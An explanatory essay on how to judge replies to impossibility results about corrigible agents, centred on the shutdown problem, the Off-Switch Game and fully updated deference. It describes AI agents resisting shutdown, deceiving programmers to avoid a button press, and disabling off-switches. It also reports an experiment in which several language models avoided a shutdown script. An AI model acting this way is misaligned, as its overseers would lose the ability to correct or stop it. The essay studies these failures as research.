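# How to tell a genuine escape from an impossibility result about agents from a change of subject

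## What an impossibility result about agents says, and what counts as a reply

An impossibility result about agents is a proof that no agent of a certain kind can have every property on a list. An agent here is any system that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a chess program, a household robot, or a language model working through a programming task. Other fields have results of this type, often called "no-go theorems". *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026), a review of those in physics, describes one as a formal argument that a set of assumptions conflicts with a theory's predictions, so that at least one assumption must be given up. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than forty results, though it marks several as unproved.

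Researchers who meet such a result usually relax an assumption or restate what they want, then show that the new version has a solution. That solution sometimes removes the danger that made people care about the original problem, and sometimes solves a different problem.

### The parts of a result

Suppose a controller opens and shuts a reservoir's gate using only the reading on a water gauge, and the gauge can show the same number at two different water levels, one safe and one dangerous. Then no such controller can both open the gate whenever the level is dangerous and keep it shut whenever the level is safe. When the gauge shows that number, the controller must either open the gate or keep it shut, and either choice is wrong at one of the two levels.

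The class of agents here is controllers that see only the gauge. The assumption is that the gauge can show one number for two levels. There are two desired properties, opening when the water is dangerous and staying shut when it is safe. In general form, the result reads:

*For every agent x in class C, if assumptions A hold, then x lacks at least one of the properties P₁, …, Pₙ.*

The village below the dam appears nowhere in that statement. Harm to the village is the motivating concern, the reason people wanted the listed properties. Because that concern is outside the mathematics, checking a proof can't settle whether a reply to the result is any good.

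In *No-Go Theorems*, Dardashti (2021) similarly divides theorems in physics into a goal, a set of physical assumptions, the mathematical structures that represent them, and a wider framework such as a particular theory. A contradiction among these parts shows that at least one of them must change. Which one should change depends on how good the reasons are for each, and those reasons come from outside the theorem.

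An impossibility result may also depend on assumptions missing from its list of conditions. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved, from five stated conditions, that physicists could combine the symmetries of space and time with the symmetries that relate types of particle only in a trivial way. Most work on the question stopped. Within a few years, three separate groups had combined them in nontrivial ways by using a more general kind of algebra than the proof assumed. The five conditions didn't include that assumption, and according to Dardashti, none of the groups had set out to get round the theorem. Brcic and Yampolskiy also found unstated assumptions in some of the AI impossibility results they surveyed.

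### Three results about agents

The best-known case concerns agents that accept correction. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. The paper asks at least four things of such an agent. It should tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It should not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least tell someone about them. And it should preserve people's ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds new systems.

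An agent with a goal usually has a reason to resist being switched off or given a different goal, since either would probably leave it with less of what it wants. Soares and colleagues want an agent without this motive. They reject the obvious fix of penalising resistance, because an agent that still has the motive will look for ways of resisting that the penalty doesn't cover.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson 2025) defines corrigibility as a property of goals. A goal is corrigible if it gives the agent no incentive to avoid shutdown or to avoid changes to its goal made through proper channels. More exactly, the agent's best actions must be the same as they would be if those changes could never take effect. This requirement is narrower than the 2015 one, since an agent could meet it and still leave a broken off-switch unrepaired.

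Most of the theorems are about shutdown, the bluntest form of correction. Thornley (2024) proves in *The Shutdown Problem* that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown button being pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so. So anyone who wants to be sure that an agent will leave the button alone must be sure that it violates at least one of those conditions. Soares and colleagues studied the button as a small model of correction in general, and wrote that they did not expect to fit literal buttons to real agents.

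A second result concerns learning what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone does not determine a unique planner–reward pair. The reward is the person's goal, and the planner is the way, possibly flawed, that they turn that goal into actions. Someone who keeps losing at chess may want to win and play badly, or may want to lose and be good at it. Preferring the simplest pair doesn't solve the problem, because it can't separate the true pair from others that would lead a machine to serve the person very badly.

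The third is about trust between an agent and its successors. Suppose an agent acts only on what it can prove, and is about to build another agent that reasons the same way. To trust the new agent, it would need a proof that the new agent's conclusions will be true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic about what a formal system can prove about its own soundness, blocks such a proof. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

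### What a reply can change

It is logically easy to avoid an impossibility theorem by giving up one of the properties it requires. A gate welded shut never opens at a safe level, but it gives up the other property completely. An agent that does nothing won't resist being shut down. Thornley points out that this isn't good enough, because if developers can make agents accept shutdown only by making them useless, they may choose to build useful agents that don't accept it. So what matters about a reply is what it gives up, and it can make its change in roughly five places.

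- It can change an assumption. For the reservoir, an engineer might assume that the gauge reads true. Replies can add assumptions as well as remove them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learning someone's goals requires simple "normative" assumptions, which no amount of observation can supply.
- It can change a desired property. The reservoir's owners might accept a few needless openings. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the demand that an agent never try to bring about its own shutdown, on the ground that an agent heading for catastrophe might do well to encourage one.
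- It can change the class of agents, for instance by giving the controller a camera. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) contains a proof that an agent maximising a single stream of reward cannot meet all of the 2015 criteria for a shutdown button across a broad class of environments. The paper's way out is an agent with several separate rewards in strict order of priority, so that the reward for doing its task counts only after the safety rewards have had their say.
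- It can change how exact the demand is. The controller might have to be right on 999 days in 1,000. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that impossibility results of the logical kind, Löb's theorem among them, rule out guarantees of 100%, which leaves weaker guarantees open.
- It can change the question. The authorities could move the village.

The boundaries between kinds of reply are loose. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) replies to the Löbian obstacle by studying agents that weigh probabilities instead of agents that need proofs, which both changes the class of agents and makes the standard of trust less exact.

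Changing the question is often cheating, but it can be a respectable reply. Arrow's theorem in economics shows that no rule for turning individual rankings of several options into one group ranking can meet a short list of fairness conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* covers replies that question the conditions, replies that alter the underlying assumptions, and work that uses Arrow's framework for other problems. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch 2023) applies the theorem to the US Forest Service, which in the mid-1990s had to plan land use in part of the Shoshone National Forest around a proposed oil and gas lease. Arrow's theorem seemed to rule out a fair way of combining what the interested parties wanted. But the Service only needed a plan that the parties would see as fair enough not to fight, not a rule that would work for every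 conceivable set of rankings. Participatory planning of this sort did lead to more durable plans.

Freeborn and colleagues argue that the goal in a no-go theorem often simplifies people's real purpose so much that reaching the goal is neither necessary nor sufficient for the purpose. When this is true of a result about agents, a reply can drop one of the listed properties and still prevent the harm, or it can deliver all of them and the harm may still happen.

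### The same change in two places

The first change on the list is to assume that the gauge is accurate. Suppose the gauge on a fish farm drifts because algae grow on it, and the owner worries that a false reading will drain a pond overnight. If a worker scrubs the gauge every morning, the assumption holds and the simple controller keeps the fish alive.

The reservoir engineers worried about a storm in which driftwood jams the gauge at a safe-looking number while the water rises. If they assume the gauge is accurate, they get the same controller and an equally valid proof that it works. The village still floods in such a storm, because the assumption excludes the storm from the problem without preventing it.

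Cuffaro (2015) describes a precedent from philosophy of physics in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*. Bell's theorem and its relatives rule out explaining certain correlations between distant particles by local causes. They leave a loophole if the measuring stations exchange a few ordinary signals before anyone brings their results together, and adjust the results to match. For one three-particle experiment, a single bit of communication is enough. As an account of how nature works, Cuffaro finds this too conspiratorial to spend research money on. But if someone claims that a closed box is a quantum computer, a sceptic may appeal to the same signals, since somebody could have built the box to cheat.

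### Three verdicts

Two terms help state the difference between the fish farm and the reservoir precisely. A failure case is a concrete situation in which an agent of the original kind causes the harm, such as the storm with the driftwood. A reformulation is a version of the problem with a different assumption, desired property or class of agents.

A *genuine escape* is a reformulation that people can solve and whose solution prevents the original failure case, like the scrubbed gauge on the fish farm. A *change of subject* is a reformulation that people can also solve, but the solution does not address the motivating concern, as at the reservoir. A *relocated difficulty* is a reformulation that prevents the failure only if somebody first solves another problem that is about as hard. The engineers would be relocating the difficulty if they answered the driftwood objection by calling for a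 gauge that no storm can jam, when nobody knows how to build one.

Hudson makes an objection of this last kind to a well-known reply to the shutdown problem, the Off-Switch Game. In that model, the agent tries to maximise a human's payoff but is unsure what that payoff is, so it treats a request to stop as evidence that stopping is best, and complies. Hudson objects that the agent must already be trying to serve the human's payoff, and that getting an agent to do so is itself a difficult open problem. Hudson proposes a rival method and so has a stake in the objection, but the model clearly does depend on the agent already having this goal.

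The three verdicts don't cover every case. A reply might prevent the flood in most storms but not in the worst ones. It might also run into a new impossibility result, which Dardashti notes is a normal outcome of changing a theorem's mathematics. A verdict on a reply is always relative to a concern, so two people who wanted the same property for different reasons can judge the same paper differently and both be right.

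### Three tests

One can judge a reply by asking whether the original failure case still occurs after the change, what new drawbacks the change brings, and whether critics accept that the new problem is the same as the old one. These tests summarize how researchers already argue with each other and are not an established standard.

Thornley uses something close to the first test, asking of each condition in the shutdown theorems whether it is feasible to train a useful agent to violate it, and whether the violation would help keep the agent shutdownable. On a quick look, no condition got a clear yes to both questions. The second test underlies Thorstad's complaint that some proposed solutions carry a high safety tax, meaning the performance an agent gives up in exchange for a safety property. Authors sometimes apply the third test to their own results. Demski and colleagues, for example,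 call one of their own theorems unsatisfying because it relies too heavily on one of its assumptions. The closest thing to a general method is Dardashti's catalogue of the ways out of a no-go theorem, but the merits of each must still be argued case by case.

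## Before testing: state the concern and find what the reply changed

A reader who starts with the reply tends to pick up its vocabulary and describe the original danger in words the reply already covers. It helps to write down the purpose and one failure case before reading the reply.

The purpose should be stated in ordinary words, without the theorem's terms. For shutdown, it might be "People should be able to stop an agent when they find that they gave it the wrong goal." The failure case should be specific enough for anyone to say whether it happened. Soares and colleagues describe a good one, in which programmers tell an agent to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans. They assume that if it does anything alarming, they can just tell it they are dissatisfied. The agent starts learning whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. When the programmers try to turn it off,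 it resists because it could no longer drug anyone.

The next step is to compare the old and new statements of the problem line by line, marking what the reply has kept, deleted, added or reworded. This includes the definitions and the list of moves that the model gives the agent, since a proof can't cover misbehaviour that the model leaves out. Each change is then checked to see whether it could let the failure case through. Most of this work is clerical. Deletions are easy to find, but rewordings take longer because a property can keep its name while its definition changes.

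### The theorem's goal and the Forest Service's purpose

Freeborn and colleagues distinguish the technical goal that a no-go theorem rules out from the general purpose that made somebody want it. In Arrow's theorem the technical goal is a rule for combining rankings that meets four conditions. The rule has to work whatever rankings people hold. If everyone prefers plan A to plan B, the group must too. Nobody may be a dictator, whose ranking always wins. And the group's choice between A and B may not depend on what anyone thinks of plan C. No rule can do all this once there are three or more options. (Freeborn and colleagues put it as three voters and two options, which swaps the numbers. With two options, an ordinary majority vote meets every condition.)

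The US Forest Service, by contrast, wanted a plan for the Shoshone National Forest that it could carry out for years without constant challenges from the oil company, local industries and other public bodies.

One way out keeps most of the technical goal. The law required an Environmental Impact Statement, and the format of these statements puts the plans in a natural order, say from least drilling to most. If each party likes a plan less the further it lies from that party's favourite, and the number of voters is odd, then some plan beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. The Service could make the number odd by counting itself twice. This reply changes one of Arrow's conditions, because the voting method now has to work only for rankings that fit the order, rather than for whatever rankings people hold. It therefore serves the purpose only if the parties' rankings do fit.

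The other way out drops the technical goal and settles for a process that the parties see as fair. Such a process may violate Arrow's conditions, and Freeborn and colleagues suggest that it may not even need to produce a ranking every time.

That is enough for the Service's purpose. But suppose a small local business had written down beforehand its own concern that the oil company shouldn't get its way just because it is bigger. A process that only seems fair might not address that concern. If the concern isn't written down first, it's tempting to choose afterwards whichever purpose the reply serves.

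### Strawson's objection and the answers to it

Philosophers have long disputed when a reformulation changes the subject. Rudolf Carnap recommended explication, which means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that can serve the same purpose. His example was replacing "warmer", as we feel it on our skin, with temperature. P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that to do this with the everyday concepts that puzzle philosophers "is not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart.

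Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, reconstructs the argument behind the slogan. Suppose a plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. It can't be both, and there seems to be no reason to say that just one of them is wrong, so perhaps the plate is neither. If they talk about temperature instead, the puzzle disappears, because a thermometer will show that at least one of them is mistaken. But this doesn't explain what went wrong in the reasoning about warm and cold. On Pinder's reading, the new concept may help to solve the old puzzle if one can still state the puzzle in the new terms, but Strawson's charge holds if the new concept has replaced the old one so completely that one can't.

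The same check works on a reformulated impossibility result, with the failure case in place of the puzzle. If the new model cannot represent the failure case, the absence of that case is no evidence that anyone has prevented it.

Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs but too crude for some. Nobody accuses a bacteriologist who uses a microtome, an instrument for cutting very thin slices, of dodging the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Pinder, following Patrick Maher, answers that the bacteriologist never had a problem about pocketknives, whereas Strawson's philosopher does want to understand the everyday concept.

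Most people who worry about shutdown want to be able to stop a dangerous machine, and they don't mind which concept gets them there. But Soares and colleagues use the button as a model of correction in general, so they are partly studying the concept itself. A trick that works only for literal buttons might satisfy an engineer who wants to stop the machine without helping Soares and colleagues understand correction.

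Later philosophers have tried to say what has to stay the same. Herman Cappelen answers that it is the topic, and that two people can use a word with different meanings and still count as having said the same thing. Belleri (2021), in *Downplaying the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering*, replies with a case about torture. The United Nations defines torture as severe suffering inflicted for certain purposes, while a 2002 US Justice Department memo required pain on the level of death, organ failure or lasting impairment. People using either definition will agree that a prisoner was tortured if he suffered organ failure, but will contradict each other if his suffering was severe but below the memo's threshold. Sundell (2020), in *Changing the Subject*, similarly finds that Cappelen's answer meets the objection in its everyday form but not in its theoretical one. So a shared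 word such as "corrigible" is little evidence of a shared subject. It's more useful to look for a case that one definition covers and the other doesn't.

Sally Haslanger and others appeal to function instead. The concept of a family has come to include more kinds of household, but Haslanger argues that it still helps people keep track of how domestic life is organised. Belleri objects that one can describe a function broadly or finely. On a fine description, people in 1952 used the concept to keep track of domestic life under a legal system built around marriage between men and women, and in 2019 they no longer did. The same difficulty arises with safety problems. Almost any reformulation preserves the function of "keeping AI safe", but almost none preserves the function of "making this utility function indifferent to this button", and a failure case fixes in advance which level of detail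 to use.

Belleri responds to a later, broader form of Strawson's objection by admitting the change but denying that it always matters. Some inquiries allow meanings to shift. Astronomers asked what a planet is after discovering many objects similar to Pluto, and in 2006 they voted for a new definition. Such an inquiry remains the same inquiry because it still aims to answer the original question. Belleri advises people to say, in both the question and the answer, which words have changed their meaning. A reformulation can do this too, for instance by using the words "corrigible, in the sense that the agent always waits for approval". Announcing a change makes it easier to judge but doesn't make it acceptable, because Belleri accepts that some changes go so far that the inquiry no longer addresses its original question, and leaves it to judgement in each case whether that has happened.

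McPherson and Plunkett (2021), in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, treat continuity as a matter of degree along several dimensions. These include whether people can still communicate smoothly, whether the old inferences still work, and whether people can go on talking about what mattered to them before. How much each dimension counts depends on the interests of the people talking. For a safety problem, the last should count most, and the written purpose records what mattered. But as *The Old Problem Problem* (2026) points out, one can stay on the subject and still not solve the original problem.

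### Three statements of the shutdown problem

Three papers state the shutdown problem in different ways. Set side by side, the statements look like this:

| | Soares and colleagues (2015) | Thornley (2024) | Thorstad (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying | The utility function gives an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button | The agent shuts down when someone presses the button | The agent shuts down on request, if its actions would lead to existential catastrophe |
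| Preventing shutdown | No incentive to prevent the pressing of the button | Doesn't try to prevent it | Doesn't try to prevent requests, in the same circumstances |
| Causing shutdown | No incentive to cause the pressing of the button | Doesn't try to cause it | Deleted |
| New agents | An incentive to build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too | Not listed | Not listed |
| Ordinary work | Otherwise maximises the programmers' utility function | Otherwise pursues goals competently | Otherwise pursues goals competently |

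Soares and colleagues give two lists. Thorstad quotes the four clauses that define corrigibility in general, while the table shows the five requirements for the shutdown problem. The four clauses don't explicitly ban causing shutdown, so a reader who starts from them could mistake the ban for Thornley's invention.

Thornley's first change is to put the requirements on the agent's behaviour instead of its incentives. Soares and colleagues put them on a utility function, the numerical score that the agent maximises. The change makes room for agents that no utility function describes. It also allows a design that Soares and colleagues reject, an agent that would gain by resisting and holds back only because of penalties. They compare penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooler. In the drug case, such an agent would leave the programmers alone until it found a way to resist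 that the penalties didn't cover.

Thornley's list also leaves out new agents. The drug-giving agent could build a second agent with no button, then shut down when asked, and the drugging would go on. "Shut down" could cover everything the agent has built, but then a solution also has to prove that all of it shuts down.

Thorstad replaces the button with a request, which brings the problem closer to the purpose, since people have many ways of telling a machine to stop. In Thorstad's version of Thornley's model, people can make the request before the agent decides what to do, so the agent can treat it as a warning that something terrible may follow. The warning helps if the agent cares about that outcome. But the drug-giving agent already knows that the programmers object, and its goal gives it no reason to care.

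The deleted ban on causing shutdown needs more care, and a small calculation shows why it was there. Suppose an agent scores 10 for finishing its task and *s* for shutting down when someone presses the button, and the chance of a press is 50%. It can give up 1 point of its task score to deceive the programmers, which cuts the chance of a press to 10%. Leaving them alone is worth 5 + 0.5*s* on average, and deceiving them is worth 8.1 + 0.1*s*, which is better when *s* is below 7.75. It can instead give up the point to alarm them, which raises the chance to 90%. That is worth 0.9 + 0.9*s*, which is better than leaving them alone when *s* is above 10.25.

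So a designer who raises *s* to stop the agent from resisting the button can raise it too far and get an agent that wants someone to press it. Soares and colleagues prove that thresholds like these exist in general. They also warn that an agent that can't press the button itself might deliberately do harm to convince people to press it.

Thorstad drops the ban on the grounds that an agent may do well to encourage its own shutdown. That seems right about an agent that gives a truthful warning, but wrong about one that starts a fire to get attention. The old clause forbids both, and deleting it allows both. A narrower edit would serve the purpose better. It would let the agent warn people truthfully but forbid it to harm or deceive anyone to bring about a shutdown.

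Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, go further than Thorstad and propose agents whose goal is to shut down. If such an agent had access to its own off-button, it would push it and have no need to frighten anyone into shutting it down. Without that access, the worry from 2015 still applies.

Thorstad's largest change is to restrict the concern to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Under this version, an agent that commits fraud and disables its off-switch can still count as a success, as long as its actions wouldn't lead to such a catastrophe. The restriction also changes what counts as evidence. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script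 to shut them down. Three models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) avoided the shutdown and carried on in 88% to 95% of trials. By Thornley's statement, this looks like a plain failure. Thorstad gives it little weight as evidence about catastrophes, partly because the task involved no significant harm and partly because other researchers found that clearer instructions removed the resistance.

The restriction makes sense for Thorstad's question, which is whether the difficulty of shutdown supports the argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. But someone who wants to stop agents with wrong goals can't simply borrow the conclusion, because most wrong goals won't end in extinction. The narrow version is also hard to apply in practice, because people who ask an agent to stop often won't know how bad things would have become. In the drug case, the programmers may have seen nothing worse than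 an odd order for opiates, and an agent that yields only to prevent an existential catastrophe would have to recognise one coming.

### Five objectives in one sum

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* keeps the names of all five requirements from 2015 but changes the model and the definitions.

The impossibility result in the paper concerns an agent that maximises a single stream of reward. The agent can turn itself off, after which it gets no reward, but the model has no person who presses an off button. The agent can also choose a move called REWIRE, which replaces all its later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward. Some states are catastrophes that people would hate, but the reward function still gives them a positive score. The proof is short. The agent won't turn itself off while it expects positive reward from continuing.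 It will rewire its rewards as soon as it can, because no other move gives it as much reward. And one can place a large reward where the agent can reach it only by going through a catastrophe.

Nayebi's reply puts the agent in a one-round game with a person. The agent can act at once, which disables the switch. It can turn itself off, or it can wait for the person to say yes or no. If it waits and the person says no, the rules of the game shut it down. Five objectives score what it does:

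| Objective | Example weight | Score before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 7 | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or turning itself off |
| Switch access | 5 | 0, less any expected change in whether the switch works |
| Truthfulness | 4 | +1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 |
| Caution | 3 | From −1 to 0, lower if the agent changes what is possible later |
| Task | 1 | From −B to B |

Nayebi calls the objectives lexicographic, which should mean that no gain on a lower objective can make up for a loss on a higher one. But the agent maximises a weighted sum of the objectives, which is a single number.

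The example weights satisfy the conditions of the theorem if B = 1 and any caution penalty is a full point (*c*_min = −1, in the paper's notation). Waiting then scores 7 on deference and acting scores −7, a difference of 14. Acting can gain at most 8 on truthfulness, 3 on caution and 2 on the task, a total of 13, so waiting always scores at least 1 point higher. If the task could be worth 2 either way instead of 1, acting could gain up to 15 and the guarantee would fail.

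Removing each in turn can show whether this result comes from separating the objectives or from rewarding the agent for waiting. Suppose the task is worth 1 if the agent does it and −1 if it doesn't, the person is going to say no, and the agent tells the truth and has no side effects whether it waits or acts. With all five objectives, waiting scores 7 + 0 + 4 + 0 − 1 = 10, and acting scores −7 + 0 + 4 + 0 + 1 = −2. Without the deference objective, waiting scores 3 and acting scores 5, so the agent acts even though it still has four separate objectives.

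The switch-access objective can't prevent this, even though acting disables the switch. Under the paper's definitions, the switch works in a given state if waiting there and hearing "no" leads to a shutdown state, and the shutdown states include every state that can be reached this way. The switch therefore counts as working everywhere, so the objective always scores 0.

If we now restore the reward for waiting and remove the separation, the agent has a single reward, which is the task score plus 7 points for waiting or −7 for anything else. Waiting is worth at least 6 and acting at most −6, so the agent waits. In the one-round theorem, the escape comes from directly rewarding the agent for waiting.

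This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because the one-round game has no REWIRE move. The many-round version has none either, since it assumes that the weighted sum is the agent's reward in every round. If someone added a REWIRE move that gave a reward of 25 a round, when the five objectives together can never give more than 12, the impossibility proof would apply to the weighted sum as it does to any other single reward. Separate rewards might not help, since an agent that can overwrite one reward can presumably overwrite five.

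The paper does give a practical reason for separation: developers could measure obedience, truthfulness and the rest with separate signals. But the guarantee for learned objectives depends on the error in their total, so a single learned reward with the same error would get the same guarantee.

The many-round version makes two more assumptions worth marking. First, it defines building a new agent so that the new agent inherits the five objectives. New agents therefore obey shutdown, but this meets the 2015 requirement only by assumption. Second, the proof needs an agent that cares very little about the future. With the example weights, a reward one round later must count for less than 1/41 of the same reward now.

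Other weights don't help much. Let γ be the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it arrives one round later. The proof requires the safety margin on caution to be larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest total score the weights allow. That margin is smaller than the caution weight. The largest total is more than four times the caution weight, because three other objectives have bigger weights. So γ has to be below 1/9, although according to the paper any value below 1/3 is enough when *c*_min = −1. For more patient agents, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards.

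Within its own model, the reply serves the purpose well in the drug case. The agent would wait, any message it sent about its plan would be true, and it would stop if the programmers said no. But the reply offers no protection against an agent that gains control of its own reward, which was the strongest temptation in the impossibility proof.

Nayebi also proves that the listed properties and a good outcome are independent. If the person approves everything, an agent that meets the one-round criteria can carry out a task worth −2 to people when stopping would have been worth −1. In another example, an agent that disables its switch benefits people. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi has to assume that stopping isn't harmful on average and that the person says no whenever going ahead looks worse than stopping. In the drug case, the programmers would have to understand what the agent was asking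 them to approve.

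## First test: does the original failure still occur?

The first test is to put the new kind of agent into the failure case written down beforehand and work out what happens.

1. Hold the case fixed. In the drug case, the programmers still make a mistake about what they want, they still find out late, and the agent can still resist them.
2. Translate the case into the reply's model. Something in the model has to stand for the programmers, for the button and for the mistake.
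3. Run the proposed agent. On paper, this means calculating its best action. With a real system, it means trying it.
4. Note any part of the case that has no counterpart in the model.

The fourth step is easy to skip because a calculation still produces a result when the model cannot represent the mistake, and that result is usually favorable.

A reply can pass the test falsely in three ways. It can assume the case away, as the reservoir engineers did when they took the gauge to be accurate. It can define the case away, so that the same events happen but no longer count as a failure. For example, restricting the shutdown problem to existential catastrophes excludes an agent that commits fraud and disables its off-switch. Or it can postpone the failure until after the period it models. A model of a single decision can't show what the agent does after a year of learning.

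### The off-switch game, worked by hand

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot and a human who can switch it off. The robot moves first. It can act at once, which bypasses the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know how much the action is worth to her. Researchers call models of this kind assistance games.

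*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. As far as Rob knows, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, and Alice knows what the booking is worth to her, she says yes 60% of the time, and those bookings are worth 30 on average. She says no the other 40%, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, so Rob asks.

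The extra 8 points come entirely from the bad bookings that Alice stops. These make up 40% of the cases and would have lost her 20 points each on average.

Now suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability *e*. Rob keeps only a share 1 − *e* of the 18 points from good bookings, and loses 8*e* on bad ones that she approves by mistake. Asking is now worth 18 − 26*e*. That falls to 10 when *e* is about 0.31, and beyond this point Rob does better not to ask. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic human, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but the trade-off is similar.)

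The general rule is short. Let *G* be the average gain from the cases where the action is good, counting the others as zero, and let *L* be the average loss from the cases where it is bad, counted the same way. If acting looks better than doing nothing, asking beats acting only while

*e* < *L* / (*G* + *L*).

For the hotel, *G* is 18 and *L* is 8. If an agent sees no chance of doing harm, its *L* is zero, so it gains nothing by asking.

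In this game's version of the drug case, the programmers play the human, and the action is giving people drugs. The programmers' mistake was to give the agent the wrong goal, but the game can't represent that mistake because it defines the robot's goal as the human's payoff. This is the assumption behind Hudson's objection, and an analysis that stops here excludes the original failure by definition.

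We can reintroduce the mistake elsewhere by supposing that the programmers gave the agent a wrong prior about what people want. A prior is the set of probabilities the agent assigns before it sees any evidence. If the prior is as wide as Rob's, the agent tells the programmers about the drugs, waits for an answer, and stops when they say no. It passes the test because it consults even programmers who answer wrongly almost a third of the time, whereas the agent of 2015 had no reason to consult anyone.

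### Fully updated deference

Suppose Rob reads Alice's old emails and learns that the hotel is worth exactly 30 to her. Booking is then worth 30. Asking is worth 30 × (1 − *e*), where *e* is Alice's error rate, so it is as good as booking only if she never makes a mistake. With a 1% error rate, asking is worth 29.7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that is certain of the payoff will defer only to a perfectly rational human.

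Human error can make asking the worse choice even when Rob is uncertain. In Neth's example, Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once is then worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so an error rate of about 1.2% is enough to make asking worse. People could easily err that often, since they misspeak, mishear and fool themselves about what they want.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, get a related result with a machine that learns. It infers a cook's taste from comparisons, such as the cook's preference for a risotto with 6.5 units of butter over one with 3.5. The human in their model can't always tell similar options apart and sometimes picks the worse one. They find that with such a human, the machine will leave its off-switch alone only if it is still uncertain about what the human wants.

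So the agent eventually stops deferring as it learns more. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into a general objection. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as a response from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to the research agenda of Russell's centre at Berkeley.

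Arbital's agent thinks three goals are equally likely to be the right one. It starts to pursue one of them and sees its programmers heading for the off-switch. It concludes that this goal was wrong, which leaves two. No single plan serves both of them well, and the agent believes people know which is right. If a compromise plan would achieve 40% of what is possible, and people left to themselves would achieve 60%, the agent does better to shut down.

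But it has another option. It can avoid the shutdown, find out which goal is right, and then pursue that goal itself. If it is much more capable than people, it might achieve nearly 100%. (These percentages are only an illustration. The argument needs the agent to be better than people at pursuing the right goal, and able to learn which one it is.)

Arbital argues that a designer who stopped the agent from learning would also remove its reason to defer. The agent defers because it thinks that what people do is connected to what is right, and that same connection lets it learn by watching them. If it thinks there is no connection, it learns nothing from seeing them reach for the switch. It will then pursue the average of the goals it can't rule out, as it would any fixed goal.

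An agent that can foresee its own learning may have a reason to resist being switched off even before it has finished learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in their conclusion that the human is the only source of information in their game, and that with another source the robot might disable the switch, learn, and then decide. In the hotel example, suppose Alice's emails are free to read and always accurate. Disabling the switch, reading the emails and booking only when the hotel is good for her is worth 18, while asking Alice, with an error rate of 1%, is worth 17.74. Rob should therefore disable the switch at the start, when he is most uncertain.

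If the emails are less reliable than Alice, asking her may still be best. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the agent's other sources of information among the conditions for deference, along with well-calibrated uncertainty and a reasonably rational human. To rely on deference, a designer would have to know that people will remain the agent's best source on what they want, even after it has read everything they ever wrote.

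### A prior that leaves out the truth

An agent can also be very uncertain and still have nothing to ask about. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI that tries to satisfy human preferences by filling the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, but isn't sure which colour that is. An order to stop might change its mind about the colour, but not about making paperclips.

The drug case has had this form since 2015. The agent doesn't know whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and never considers that people might want neither. Suppose its prior puts the value of drugging people somewhere between 20 and 80. Acting is then worth 50, and so is asking an infallible human. If the human errs 1% of the time, asking is worth 49.5, so the agent drugs people without asking, however terrible the drugs really are. The theorem in the off-switch paper doesn't rule this out, because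 it guarantees a positive incentive to defer only if the agent assigns some probability to both harm and benefit.

| What the agent thinks the action is worth | Acting at once | Asking someone who never errs | Error rate at which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| Exactly 30 | 30 | 30 | 0% |
| 20 to 80 | 50 | 50 | 0% |

The last row has as much uncertainty as many real forecasts, but the result is as bad as with certainty. Uncertainty helps only if the agent is uncertain about whether it is doing harm.

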